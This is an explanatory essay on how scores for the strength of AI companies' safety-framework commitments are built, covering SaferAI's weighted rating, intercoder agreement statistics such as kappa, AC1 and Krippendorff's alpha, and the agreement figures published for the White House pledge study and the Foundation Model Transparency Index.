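# Reliability and validity of scores for the strength of AI safety commitments

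## What a commitment-strength score is and how one is built

A commitment-strength score is a number meant to show how firmly a text binds its author. In AI governance, the texts are mostly safety frameworks, which are published policies describing how AI developers will identify, assess and limit severe risks from their models, such as large cyberattacks, help with building biological weapons, or a system that escapes human control. Researchers produce the score by assigning values to features of a framework's wording and content, then combining those values. The scores let a regulator, investor or journalist compare a dozen companies at a glance, but the value of the comparison depends on how the features were rated and combined.

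Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, according to Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024). Their paper, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, describes four usual components: an analysis of how a model could cause a catastrophe, tests for dangerous capabilities, safeguards matched to the test results, and internal rules for keeping to the policy. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, another 13 companies promised to write frameworks of their own. Under California's SB-53, a large developer now faces fines of up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that it remains unclear what would count as a violation.

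### Strong and weak clauses

The bindingness of a commitment is how far it narrows what its author can later do without breaking it. Suppose one company writes "we will pause if X" and another writes "we may consider pausing where appropriate". Either company could say it has a pause policy, but the first clause is more binding. The first company breaks its commitment if it carries on after X. It is hard to think of anything that would break the second company's commitment, since even if it never paused or discussed pausing, it could reply that it did not find a pause appropriate.

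Three features of wording account for most of the difference. One is specificity, which is how exactly a text states who will do what, when and at what threshold. "We will pause if X" names an actor, an action and a trigger, but leaves open whether the pause covers training or only the release of models, how long it lasts, and who decides that X has happened. The second clause has no trigger, and its only action is to consider.

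Conditionality is how far a promised action depends on stated conditions. The first clause is conditional too, and its strength depends on the condition X. Outsiders can check X if it is a result on a published test, but if X includes what competitors do, the company's duty shrinks or grows with their conduct. In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic kept the option to lower its required safeguards if another developer had reached the same dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection.

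An exit option is wording that lets the author suspend, override, reinterpret or amend the commitment. The second clause contains two, "may" and "where appropriate". The first has none, but one could appear later in the document. OpenAI's framework, for example, assigns risk review to an internal Safety Advisory Group but lets the company's leadership decide without the group.

A commitment can be strong on one feature and weak on another. For example, "We will stop training within 24 hours of a failed test, unless the chief executive decides otherwise" is very specific but very easy to escape. A commitment-strength score therefore has to draw on several coded features, and somebody has to decide how much each one counts.

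### From text to ranking

Building a score starts with choosing which documents to read. In its first ratings, in 2024, SaferAI, a research organisation that assesses AI companies' risk management, scored everything a company had made public. For the later study, Stelling and colleagues, who work there, read only the frameworks. They argue that research papers and model cards (the technical summaries that accompany a model's release) may record something a company did only once, and that including them would favour companies that publish a great deal. The decision is defensible, but it means that a promise or an escape clause in an unread document cannot affect the score. The score also depends on which version of a document is read. The study covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy; version 3, which dropped the unilateral pause commitments, appeared in February 2026, after the assessment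 had closed.

The coding unit, the piece of text that receives a code, can be a sentence, a single commitment or a whole document. A coder who works sentence by sentence will record "we will pause if X" as firm and may never connect it with a later sentence that lets the board waive it. A coder who judges the whole document sees both sentences but must decide how much the exception weakens the commitment. Coders may also count one passage several times. For example, Amazon's framework has a short passage on its network of red-teamers, experts who probe a model for weaknesses. SaferAI's coders cited it under the criteria for searching internally for unknown risks (10%) and for having outsiders do so (10%), and also under a criterion on feeding the findings into risk models, where it earned nothing.

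The codebook is the set of written rules coders use to decide what to look for and which value to give it. Misclassification occurs when a coder gives a unit a different code from the one the rules, correctly applied, would produce. Coders can also honestly disagree where the rules leave room for judgement. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung proposed a rubric of seven broad criteria, including credibility and robustness, each graded from A to F with the help of 21 indicators. They warned that many of the criteria are hard to measure objectively and that graders might struggle to tell the six grades apart. Narrower items reduce the need for judgement but do not eliminate it. Careful coding also cannot make up for gaps in the codebook. If it has no item for exit options, for example, every coder will overlook them.

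Then the researchers combine the criteria, usually as a weighted average. The total can mislead even when every value is right, because the weights express somebody's view of what matters. Leaving weights out does not avoid the problem. The A-to-F rubric treats its seven criteria alike, and its authors list this as a limitation because the criteria are unlikely to be equally important. Averages are also compensatory: a high value on one criterion makes up for a low value on another. Whether a detailed chapter on encryption should make up for a missing pause commitment depends on the purpose of the score.

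The last step is to rank the companies, which discards the size of the gaps between their scores. In SaferAI's results, Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33% and the Emirati company G42 24%. Ranking them first, second and third makes the gaps look equal. A two-point change in one company's score could reverse the order of Anthropic and OpenAI but would leave G42 third.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated, for example when another coder uses the same codebook or the same coder tries again a month later. Validity, or more exactly construct validity, is the degree to which a score measures the concept its makers claim it measures. Coding errors and disagreements reduce reliability first. Poorly chosen documents or weights and gaps in the codebook reduce validity, and repeating the measurement will not reveal these faults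 because the repetition has them too.

High agreement between coders cannot show by itself that a score measures how binding a framework's commitments are. Suppose a computer program counts how often the word "will" occurs in a framework and reports the count as commitment strength. The program is perfectly reliable because it always returns the same count for the same text, a consistency no team of human coders could match. But it gives one point to "we will pause if X" and one point to "we will consider whether a pause might at some stage be appropriate". The count mostly measures length, so a forty-page framework would score higher than a four-page one almost regardless of their content.

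Low agreement between coders is direct evidence of error. If one coder gives a clause 25% and another gives it 75% under the same rules, at least one value is wrong, whatever concept the score is meant to measure.

### SaferAI's rating

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. They disclose that SaferAI had helped write G42's framework. They scored each company on 65 weighted criteria, for a total of 780 scores. With each score they published supporting quotations, a rationale and suggestions for improvement, more than 100,000 words in all. Two researchers split the initial scoring, and two others reviewed it.

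The criteria come from a scheme that several of the same researchers published earlier in 2025, based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total score. Risk identification covers how a company finds and models threats. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk it will accept and the thresholds that follow from this. Risk treatment covers the safeguards and the monitoring of whether they work. Risk governance covers who decides, who checks and who is told.

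Every criterion has a checklist, and the coder places the framework on one of seven levels:

| Level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0% | No mention |
| 10% | Barely acknowledged |
| 25% | Partially addressed, with sparse detail |
| 50% | Moderately addressed, with important gaps |
| 75% | Well addressed, with minor gaps |
| 90% | Excellent and comprehensive |
| 100% | The highest possible standard |

The steps are smaller at the ends of the scale because the researchers think it takes more precision to tell absence from minimal presence than to tell apart two middling treatments. The levels describe how fully a company covers a subject. Under a separate rule, discretionary language ("we may consider") scores lower than a firm commitment ("we will"), but the published method does not specify by how much. For example, Google DeepMind wrote in version 2.0 of its framework that a safety case (a structured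 argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe) "will be updated" through further testing and revised threat models. In version 3.0, it wrote that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary", and this change contributed to a lower score on the criterion for monitoring safeguards.

The score for Amazon's pause policy shows how the method works. The relevant checklist has three elements: a commitment to pause development or deployment until the company's controls are good enough, a description of how it would pause before the risk becomes unacceptable, and a description of how it would withdraw a model already in use. Amazon states several times that it will not deploy a model beyond its danger thresholds without appropriate safeguards. That wording is firm enough, but the coders gave Amazon 25% because the action it promises is narrow. They reasoned that Amazon does not commit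 to stopping development, and that some of its sentences mention only public deployment, so the promise may not cover use inside the company.

This criterion makes up 20% of a group of criteria, the group makes up 65% of the dimension of risk analysis and evaluation, and the dimension makes up 25% of the total. Multiplying the published weights gives

0.20 × 0.65 × 0.25 = 0.0325,

so the pause policy decides 3.25% of a company's overall score. Amazon's 25% on it is worth about 0.8 of a percentage point. Its total of 18% is the plain average of its four dimension scores, which are 11%, 16%, 23% and 22%.

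Not everything in the instrument is an average. Where two practices can serve the same end, the better of the two counts. For containment, meaning the security measures that protect a model from theft, the formula is

containment = max(0.6a + 0.4b, c),

where *a* is the score for describing the measures precisely, *b* the score for proof that they suffice, and *c* the score for having outside experts verify them. Amazon has 90% on *a*, 50% on *b* and 0% on *c*, and so receives 74%. The reasoning is that strong outside checking can replace detailed public promises. The same rule governs safeguards against misuse. In the published scores it never makes a difference in either place, because no company's score for outside verification exceeds its average on the other two items. A company that hired demanding auditors and published little would be the first to benefit.

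The rating was built to record how much of a mature risk-management system a company describes in its framework, with a penalty for discretion, so it is not a pure measure of how binding the company's commitments are. For example, a company can earn credit on one criterion for a strong "tone from the top" without promising any particular act. Stelling and colleagues also state that they assess whether a process is present in the text, not whether it is well designed. A company can therefore earn a good score for defining a threshold clearly even if the threshold is too high to catch anything.

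### What the four main scores count

SaferAI's rating often appears beside three other scores. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of outside experts grades nine companies on their overall safety practice, from risk assessment to governance. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, first issued in 2023 by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures how much developers disclose about their models. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), a Stanford-led study, scores what companies have publicly done about the pledges they made to the White House in 2023.

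| Score | What it counts | Evidence | Form of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI's rating (Stelling and colleagues) | Content and wording of framework texts | Twelve published frameworks | 0–100%, from 65 weighted criteria |
| AI Safety Index (Future of Life Institute) | Overall safety practice | Public materials and a company survey, to June 3, 2026 | Letter grades, informed by 37 indicators in six domains |
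| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Transparency | Developers' disclosures | Points out of 100 |
| White House study (*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*) | Conduct against a pledge | Public information about companies' actions | 0–100% on a rubric |

A company can do well on one of these scores and badly on another without either being wrong. OpenAI scores 83% for its conduct against the White House pledges and 33% for the text of its framework. Amazon scores at least 60% for conduct and 18% for its framework. The scores also cover different companies. The Future of Life Institute gives Mistral, the French developer, a failing grade, while SaferAI doesn't score it because Mistral published no framework after signing the Seoul commitments.

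## Agreement between coders and how it is measured

All these scores depend on people who read material and assign it values, so it matters whether other people would have assigned the same ones. Intercoder agreement is how often people who code the same material independently give it the same value. The simplest measure is percent agreement, the percentage of coded units to which two coders gave the same value.

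Percent agreement is hard to compare between studies because the agreement expected from guessing depends on the number of categories. Two coders who guess evenly will agree on about half the units when the choice is "yes" or "no", but on about one in seven when they use SaferAI's seven-level scale. Agreement of 70% is therefore a much better result on the seven-level scale than on a yes-or-no item. Statisticians have proposed several coefficients that correct for chance agreement, which differ mainly in their definition of chance.

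### Kappa and pi

Suppose two coders read the same 100 commitments and mark whether each contains an exit option. The counts below come from a made-up example in *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, a chapter by the statistician K. L. Gwet.

| | Coder 2: exit option | Coder 2: none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder 1: exit option | 35 | 20 | 55 |
| Coder 1: none | 5 | 40 | 45 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

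The coders agree on 35 + 40 commitments, so percent agreement is 75%. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, compares this with the agreement the coders would reach if each kept their usual rate of "yes" but ignored the texts. Coder 1 finds an exit option in 55% of the commitments and coder 2 in 40%. By chance they would both say yes to 0.55 × 0.40 = 22% of them and both say no to 0.45 × 0.60 = 27%, which makes 49% in all. The formula is

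κ = (A − E) / (1 − E),

where *A* is the observed agreement and *E* the agreement expected by chance. Here κ = (0.75 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.51, so the coders achieved about half of the agreement that was available beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

Scott's pi, which is five years older, uses the same formula but calculates *E* from the two coders' pooled rate. Together they said "exit option" 95 times out of 200, or 47.5% of the time. That gives *E* = 0.475² + 0.525² = 0.501 and a pi of 0.50.

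Pi and kappa are close here, as they usually are, but they suit different questions. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, explain that pi concerns arbitrary coders, while kappa concerns the two people who coded the data. If one of them is strict and the other lenient, kappa treats part of their disagreement as expected, so it is never lower than pi on the same table. A team that wants to know whether other coders could reproduce its scores from the codebook should therefore prefer pi, or Krippendorff's alpha, which defines chance agreement in a similar way.

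### When almost every text lacks the feature

Kappa can be very low even when coders agree on nearly everything. In each of the two invented tables below, two coders look for a feature in 100 texts and agree on 90.

| | Balanced | Almost always absent |
|---|---|---|
| Both coders find the feature | 45 | 1 |
| Only coder 1 finds it | 5 | 5 |
| Only coder 2 finds it | 5 | 5 |
| Neither finds it | 45 | 89 |
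| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 88.7% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

The prevalence problem arises when a feature is rare. Two coders who each mark a few texts at random will still agree on most texts, because neither marks them. Chance agreement is therefore high, and a handful of disagreements removes most of the possible agreement beyond chance.

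Artstein and Poesio think the low value is justified because reliability means being able to tell the categories apart, and the test of this is whether coders agree on the rare one. In the right-hand column, each coder found the feature in six texts, but they agreed on only one of those texts. If the feature is a clause that lets the board waive the whole policy, the texts that contain it matter most, and 90% agreement would hide that the coders can't reliably find them.

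When there are few texts, however, a single judgement can move kappa from 0 to 1, the worst and best results anyone would expect to see. Suppose two coders search twelve frameworks, the number SaferAI scored, for such a clause. Coder 1 finds it in one framework and coder 2 in none. They agree on eleven out of twelve, or 92%, but kappa is 0, as it always is when one coder gives every text the same value and the other does not. If coder 2 had found the clause in that framework too, kappa would have been 1.

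*Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) uses social media comments to track harms from AI. Kappa fell to 0.000 on some subsets because one annotator chose the dominant category every time, so the study also reports percent agreement and Gwet's AC1. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), which compares language models as judges of safety, also reports raw agreement alongside chance-corrected figures.

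Gwet designed AC1 to avoid the problem. He assumes that coders guess only on some of the units, by tossing a fair coin, and are certain about the rest. AC1 has the same formula as kappa, but for two categories

E = 2p(1 − p),

where *p* is the pooled rate of "yes". According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, this chance term can never exceed 0.5. In the right-hand column *p* is 0.06, so *E* is only 0.11 and AC1 comes out at 0.89.

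Coders may write "absent" on most texts because they can see that the feature is absent, and *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* criticises kappa for giving them no credit for this. Kappa calculates expected agreement as if coders always guessed, but a coder who finds no mention of whistleblowers in a short framework is hardly guessing.

But AC1 can also be high when coding is poor. Vach and Gerke (2023) point out in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* that AC1's term for chance agreement, 2p(1 − p), is the probability that two independent coders who each find a feature at rate p will disagree. AC1 therefore rises as the categories become more lopsided, even at the same percent agreement, and can come close to 1 when the coders' decisions are independent. In their example, both coders find a feature in 90% of units and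 agree on 80%, the lowest agreement possible at those rates, because they never agree that the feature is absent. AC1 is 0.76 and kappa is −0.11.

On that evidence AC1 can't replace kappa, though kappa alone is a poor measure of agreement when a feature appears in only one or two of a dozen frameworks. The best remedy is to publish the full table of counts, as Artstein and Poesio recommend. Readers can then compute whichever coefficient they prefer and check whether the coders agreed on the rare cases.

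### More coders, gaps and ordered levels

When three or more coders rate a unit, some may agree while others don't, so Joseph Fleiss measured the proportion of pairs that agree. If two coders out of three find an exit option in a commitment, one of the three possible pairs agrees, and agreement on that commitment is 0.33. *A* is the average of these proportions over all commitments, and *E* is calculated from the pooled rates. Many studies call the resulting coefficient "Fleiss' kappa", but Artstein and Poesio point out that it extends Scott's pi.

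Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, is the most flexible of the common coefficients. Its formula uses disagreement:

α = 1 − Do / De,

where *Do* is the average disagreement between values that coders gave to the same unit, and *De* is the average disagreement to expect if the same values had fallen on units at random. For two coders and unordered categories it is almost the same as pi. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, works through a case with four coders, twelve units and seven missing values. Alpha uses whatever pairs exist. One unit has a value from only one coder, and that value drops out because there is nothing to compare it with.

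Alpha also depends on the type of scale. In Krippendorff's example, the same data give an alpha of 0.743 if the five categories are treated as names, 0.815 if they are treated as ranks, and 0.849 if they are treated as numbers at equal distances. Alpha is higher on the ordered scales because most of the disagreements are between neighbouring values, which count for less on those scales.

Safety scores often use ordered scales. SaferAI's levels run from 0% to 100%, and Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, propose ordered anchors for scoring governments' AI policies. Confusing 25% with 50% is a smaller error than confusing 0% with 100%, but in plain kappa both count as one disagreement. Weighted kappa, which Cohen added in 1968, multiplies each disagreement by a distance that the researchers choose:

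κw = 1 − Do / De.

This looks the same as alpha, but *De* comes from each coder's own rates, as in ordinary kappa.

Two hypothetical pairs of coders each score 100 texts at 0%, 50% or 100%. Every coder gives 0% to 35 texts, 50% to 30 and 100% to 35, and each pair disagrees on 20 texts. When the first pair disagrees, their scores are always one level apart, while in the second pair one coder always gives 0% and the other 100%.

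| | One level apart | Two levels apart |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Plain kappa | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Weighted kappa, plain distance | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Weighted kappa, squared distance | 0.86 | 0.43 |

The choice between plain and squared distances is a judgement, and it changes the result a good deal. Because the levels on SaferAI's scale are unevenly spaced, researchers must also choose whether to measure distance in percentage points or in levels. Squaring the difference in percentage points makes confusing 0% with 100% sixteen times as serious as confusing 25% with 50%. It also makes confusing 0% with 10% almost negligible, which defeats the purpose of the small steps at the ends of the scale. Counting levels would make all confusions between neighbouring levels equally serious. A weighted coefficient is hard to interpret unless the researchers publish the distances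 they used.

| Measure | Number of coders | Categories | Copes with missing values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scott's pi | Two | Unordered | No |
| Cohen's kappa | Two | Unordered | No |
| Fleiss's coefficient | Three or more | Unordered | No |
| Weighted kappa | Two | Ordered | No |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number | Unordered or ordered | Yes |

The table describes the standard versions, and statisticians have extended several of them. Alpha is the natural choice for most commitment-strength scores. It applies to one variable at a time, so an instrument with 65 criteria needs 65 values. A single pooled figure could hide a criterion on which the coders barely agree.

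### Where a commitment begins and ends

The discussion so far assumes that the coders are coding the same units. If one coder treats "we will pause if X" as a complete commitment and another joins it to the sentence that lets the board waive it, they will probably give different codes even if they understand "firm" the same way. If the researchers compare only the codes, they will try to fix the definition of firmness when the problem is the rule for dividing the text.

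Agreement on units therefore needs its own measurement, and the web page *Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability* offers separate software for it. Krippendorff's coefficient for units has the same form as alpha, but it measures disagreement by squaring the lengths of text that two coders' units don't share. If one coder marks sentences 10 to 12 and another marks sentences 11 to 14, they differ by one sentence at the start and two at the end, so the disagreement is 1² + 2² = 5. If the second coder marks nothing there, the disagreement is 3² = 9. The method assumes that one coder's units never overlap, so it would not work for a codebook that treats an exit clause both as a unit and as part of a larger commitment.

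People tend to agree roughly on where a passage is but disagree on exactly where it starts and ends. Artstein and Poesio give an example in which two coders divide a text of 50 utterances into two segments and place the break one utterance apart. The coders agree on 96% of the positions, but the chance-corrected value is only 0.65 because boundaries are rare. In an experiment by Artstein and Poesio, people marked the stretch of dialogue that a word such as "that" referred to. Alpha was above 0.99 with positions measured from the start of the dialogue, and below 0.17 with positions measured from the word itself.

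Researchers can avoid the problem by fixing the units in advance, for instance by treating each sentence as a unit or scoring whole documents. Coders who score whole documents still have to decide which passages count as evidence, and their disagreements about this can go unrecorded.

### What counts as good agreement

Two sets of cut-offs are widely used. Researchers who analyse texts mostly follow Krippendorff, who in 1980 proposed relying on values above 0.80 and drawing only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.80. Medical researchers often use the labels that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* lists these as slight (up to 0.20), fair (up to 0.40), moderate (up to 0.60), substantial (up to 0.80) and almost perfect (above 0.80).

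Landis and Koch's bands and Krippendorff's limits are both conventions, and nobody derived either set from the harm that a given amount of error would do. Landis and Koch acknowledged that their bands were arbitrary. Krippendorff described his lower limit as highly tentative, according to Artstein and Poesio, and later called even 0.80 a low standard.

The same agreement value can be acceptable under one convention and too low under another. *Rater Dependence in Emergency Department Catheter-Appropriateness Audits* reports how often hospital raters agreed on whether patients met the criteria for a catheter. One rater matched the senior rater on 91.2% of decisions, with a kappa of 0.63. Landis and Koch would call this kappa substantial agreement, but by Krippendorff's standard it is too low even for tentative conclusions. AC1 for the same decisions was 0.885, which would be "almost perfect"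 on Landis and Koch's scale. Vach and Gerke object to applying these labels to AC1, since Landis and Koch wrote them for kappa and AC1 usually gives higher values.

How much agreement is enough depends on how people will use the score. Ranking two companies whose totals are a point apart, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's are, requires far more precision than telling a strong framework from a weak one. Showing that coders agreed more than they would by chance is a very weak result, so Artstein and Poesio recommend a confidence interval, a range of values that the data leave plausible. With only a dozen frameworks, that range will often be wide enough to include both good and poor agreement.

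### Coding apart, and making the same mistake

Coders usually meet to settle their differences, since a published score needs one value for each criterion. This is fine, but the agreement figure has to come from the values they recorded before the meeting. Agreement after the meeting is always 100%, which shows only that they reached a decision. The more senior coder may have won most of the arguments, and another pair using the same codebook might have settled on different values.

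Krippendorff's conditions for a proper test of agreement, as Artstein and Poesio summarise them, require at least three coders, chosen by stated criteria, who work independently from written instructions fixed in advance. Coders are not independent if they consult each other over hard cases, decide by majority vote, or check a colleague's scores with those scores in view. *Move Fast and Mend Things* correctly measured agreement from its two annotators' separate codes, before they resolved their differences. If a discussion leads the team to rewrite the codebook, the old agreement figure no longer applies, and the coders need to try the new rules on fresh texts.

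Even perfect agreement on a properly independent test can't show that the codes are right. Suppose a trainer tells three coders that "we aim to" expresses a firm commitment, although the codebook classes it as weak. All three will code every such clause as firm, alpha will be 1, and all of those codes will be wrong. Artstein and Poesio compare this to witnesses who share a prejudice and give the same wrong account. They also warn that coders who have worked together for years may agree because they know the research's purpose rather than because the written rules are clear.

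Adding coders reduces the chance of a shared misreading, but not if they all attended the same training session. A more revealing test is to give the codebook to people who neither helped write it nor had contact with the original coders. If the trainer wrongly taught the original coders to classify "we aim to" as strong, and the new coders classify it as weak, the mistake will show up as disagreement.

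## What the published agreement figures for AI safety scores show

Only two of the four main scores have a published agreement figure. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* reports one for its scoring of the 2023 pledges, and the Foundation Model Transparency Index has reported one with each of its three editions. SaferAI's process could not produce one, and the Future of Life Institute does not publish its panellists' individual grades.

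### The White House pledges

Sixteen companies signed the eight White House commitments, which include red-teaming, watermarks and the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each a verbatim excerpt from the White House text. A company scored 1 on an indicator if documents it had made public by December 31, 2024 showed that it had done what the excerpt describes. Otherwise it scored 0, which can mean that it did nothing or that it published nothing about what it did.

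Two of the authors independently scored 16 companies on 30 indicators, with a source and a quotation for each of the 480 scores. They agreed on 363 scores (75.6%), and the whole team then discussed the other 117 and settled on final scores. The authors call the 75.6% agreement "substantial agreement", which is one of Landis and Koch's labels for kappa, but they don't report kappa.

The average score allows a rough estimate. It was 53.3%, so if both coders said "yes" at that rate, they would agree by chance on 0.533² + 0.467² = 50.2% of the scores, and

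κ = (0.756 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502) = 0.51.

The researchers did not report this estimate or the others below, which are calculated from published figures. A kappa of 0.51 is "moderate" on Landis and Koch's scale, but by Krippendorff's standard it is too low to support even tentative conclusions.

The assumption about the coders' rates has little effect on kappa. The final rate was set after discussion, and the coders' original rates may have differed from it, but if both coders had the same rate, anywhere from 40% to 60%, kappa would be 0.49 to 0.51. If all 117 disagreements went the same way because one coder was more lenient, kappa would still be only about 0.54.

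A bigger problem is that the estimate treats all 30 indicators as equally hard to pass. Every company passed the indicator on reporting its models' capabilities, and none passed the one on helping citizens understand the technology. Coders who knew only how often companies pass each indicator, and guessed at those rates, would agree on far more than half of the scores. On average 8.5 of the 16 companies passed an indicator, with a standard deviation of 4.9. Dividing both by 16 gives a mean pass rate *m* of 0.531 and a standard deviation *s* of 0.306, and chance agreement becomes

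E = 1 − 2(m − m² − s²) = 0.69.

Kappa then falls to about 0.2. This stricter figure is more relevant to ranking companies, because all the companies face the same indicators, and coders who agree only on which indicators are easy or hard have not agreed on which company did better. But 0.2 is probably too low. Stray judgements pull an indicator's pass rate away from 0% and 100%, so the coders' original scores were probably less lopsided than the final ones, and chance agreement lower.

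The 117 disputes average about seven of the 30 indicators per company, or 24 percentage points. Some went in a company's favour and others against it, so they would partly cancel out. Even if the discussions had settled each dispute at random, a company's total would typically have moved by only 1.4 indicators. That is enough to reorder the top four companies, which were OpenAI (25 indicators passed), Anthropic (24), Google (23) and Microsoft (22), but it would hardly ever put OpenAI below IBM (16).

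Clerical errors can be larger than the gaps between the top companies' scores. The paper lists Adobe at 36.7%, or 11 indicators, but its averages for all companies and for the companies that signed in September 2023 can be reproduced only if Adobe passed 15 indicators.

The authors attribute much of the disagreement to the pledges, which are often vague and don't make clear how they apply to a particular company. One pledge is to empower "trust and safety teams", the staff who deal with misuse of a company's products. A company passed if it named such a team and documented that the team had adequate resources or the authority to act on risks. Only Google and Inflection passed. Even with this criterion, a coder has to decide what resources are adequate. The authors developed criteria like this one during the scoring, partly in response to disagreements. The 75.6% agreement therefore at least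 partly reflects coding under unfinished rules, and new coders using the final criteria might agree more often.

### Three editions of the transparency index

The White House study took its method from the first edition of the transparency index, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023), which scored ten developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Two researchers independently scored each developer on each indicator and agreed on 85.2% of the 1,000 scores, with a published kappa of 0.67. Estimating kappa from the average score of 37 out of 100 gives 0.68, so this shortcut works well in the one case where it can be checked.

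The later editions report percent agreement but not kappa. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) reports 85.3% agreement for 14 developers, and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports 89.4% for 13.

| Score | Percent agreement | Average final score | Estimated kappa | Disputed indicators per company |
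|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House study | 75.6% | 53% | 0.51 | 7.3 of 30 |
| Transparency index, 2023 | 85.2% | 37% | 0.68 (published: 0.67) | 14.8 of 100 |
| Transparency index, 2024 | 85.3% | 58% | 0.70 | 14.7 of 100 |
| Transparency index, 2025 | 89.4% | 41% | 0.78 | 10.6 of 100 |

The 2025 estimate is slightly too high. After the two researchers had finished coding, the companies saw their scores and sent replies that raised the average by 9.7 points. The researchers had therefore answered "yes" closer to 31% of the time than 41%, which gives a kappa of about 0.75. The estimates for all three editions fall between Krippendorff's two limits.

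The White House study and the index share a method and several researchers, so the ten-point gap in agreement probably has a lot to do with the items being scored. The index's researchers wrote their own indicators, so they could make them concrete, such as whether a developer discloses the size of its model. The White House team had to work with phrases such as "advance privacy". A pledge does little to limit what a company may do if two careful readers often can't agree on whether the company has kept it.

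The rise in agreement in 2025 is harder to explain. Wan and colleagues rewrote most of the indicators that year and made several of them stricter, which may have left less to judgement. But they also scored different companies, and two coders will easily agree about a company that discloses almost nothing. A change in how the team collected information is a weaker explanation. In 2024 the team stopped searching for information itself and asked developers to submit reports that addressed each indicator, partly to make scoring less subjective, but agreement rose by only a tenth of a percentage point that year.

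About 11 points per company were disputed in 2025, too few to change the broad ranking, in which the top three companies averaged 78 points, the middle seven 36 and the bottom three 15. The order within the middle group, where scores ran from 26 to 46, is much less certain. The order of companies with close scores was also uncertain in 2023. OpenAI finished one point ahead of Stability AI that year, and each had about 15 disputed indicators if the disputes were evenly spread across companies.

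### Finding the evidence

Two coders can also agree on a wrong score because neither has seen the relevant document. In the White House study, both coders started from sources the team had already compiled, so their agreement is weak evidence that another team would have found the same evidence. The 2023 index is a better test of this, since some of its disagreements arose because one researcher had overlooked something.

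Wan and colleagues measured the problem more directly. Six of their 13 companies submitted no report, so the team searched for the information itself and also had an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4 search for it. For the average company, the agent found more relevant information than the people did on 13 of the 100 indicators, and the people found more on eight. The extra information would not always have changed a score, and people had to remove irrelevant material from the agent's results. Still, 13 indicators is more than the 10.6 on which the two coders disagreed. The team merged both sets of findings before scoring. If it had relied only on its own search, both coders could have given a company a 0 on an indicator even though the relevant information was public.

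Companies' replies are another check for missed evidence. In 2023, eight of the ten developers contested an average of 8.75 scores each and gained an average of 1.25 points. This suggests that most of the contested scores were sound, at least as the researchers read their own rules. However, the replies can only help catch scores that are too low, because a company has no reason to report a point it didn't deserve.

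### Why SaferAI has no agreement figure

SaferAI's coders had to choose among seven levels, which is harder than answering yes or no. One researcher did the initial scoring for three of the four dimensions, and another did it for the fourth. Two more reviewed all the scores, and the team revisited disagreements until none remained.

This process yields no agreement figure because only one person scored each item independently, and the reviewers knew that person's score. A reviewer who would have given 50% on their own may well accept a colleague's 25% if the reasons look sensible. A count of the scores that reviewers changed would measure how often they objected, not how often they would have given the same score independently.

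The ranking is protected from differences in how strict the coders were, because the same person first scored all twelve companies on a given dimension and a generally strict coder would have marked them all down. Comparisons between dimensions are less protected, because lower scores on one dimension may reflect weaker frameworks or a stricter coder.

For some purposes, the quotations and rationales that Stelling and colleagues published with their scores are more useful than a coefficient. A reader could not tell from an alpha of 0.75 which scores were wrong. But a reader, or the company itself, can look up why Amazon received 25% for its pause policy, compare the reasoning with the framework, and object to that score. However, a reader who has seen the rationale already knows which score to expect, and finding a score reasonable is much easier than reaching it independently. On a seven-level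 scale, a coder could write a respectable defence of either 25% or 50% for many of the frameworks.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared nine passages that Stelling and colleagues quote with page references against a separately collected set of frameworks, and all nine matched. This small check, the only outside one so far, supports the accuracy of the quotations but doesn't test the levels.

### Language models as second coders

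Zhu's own study has the most detailed reliability checks of any work discussed here. It measures how often developers change a safety framework without identifying the change in their own account of the revision, such as a changelog. The study compares 710 commitments between two versions of a framework. Each is coded for whether it changed materially, what the outcome was (for example, strengthened, weakened or removed), and whether the developer announced the change fully, partly or not at all. A Claude model coded the commitments first, and Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 individually.

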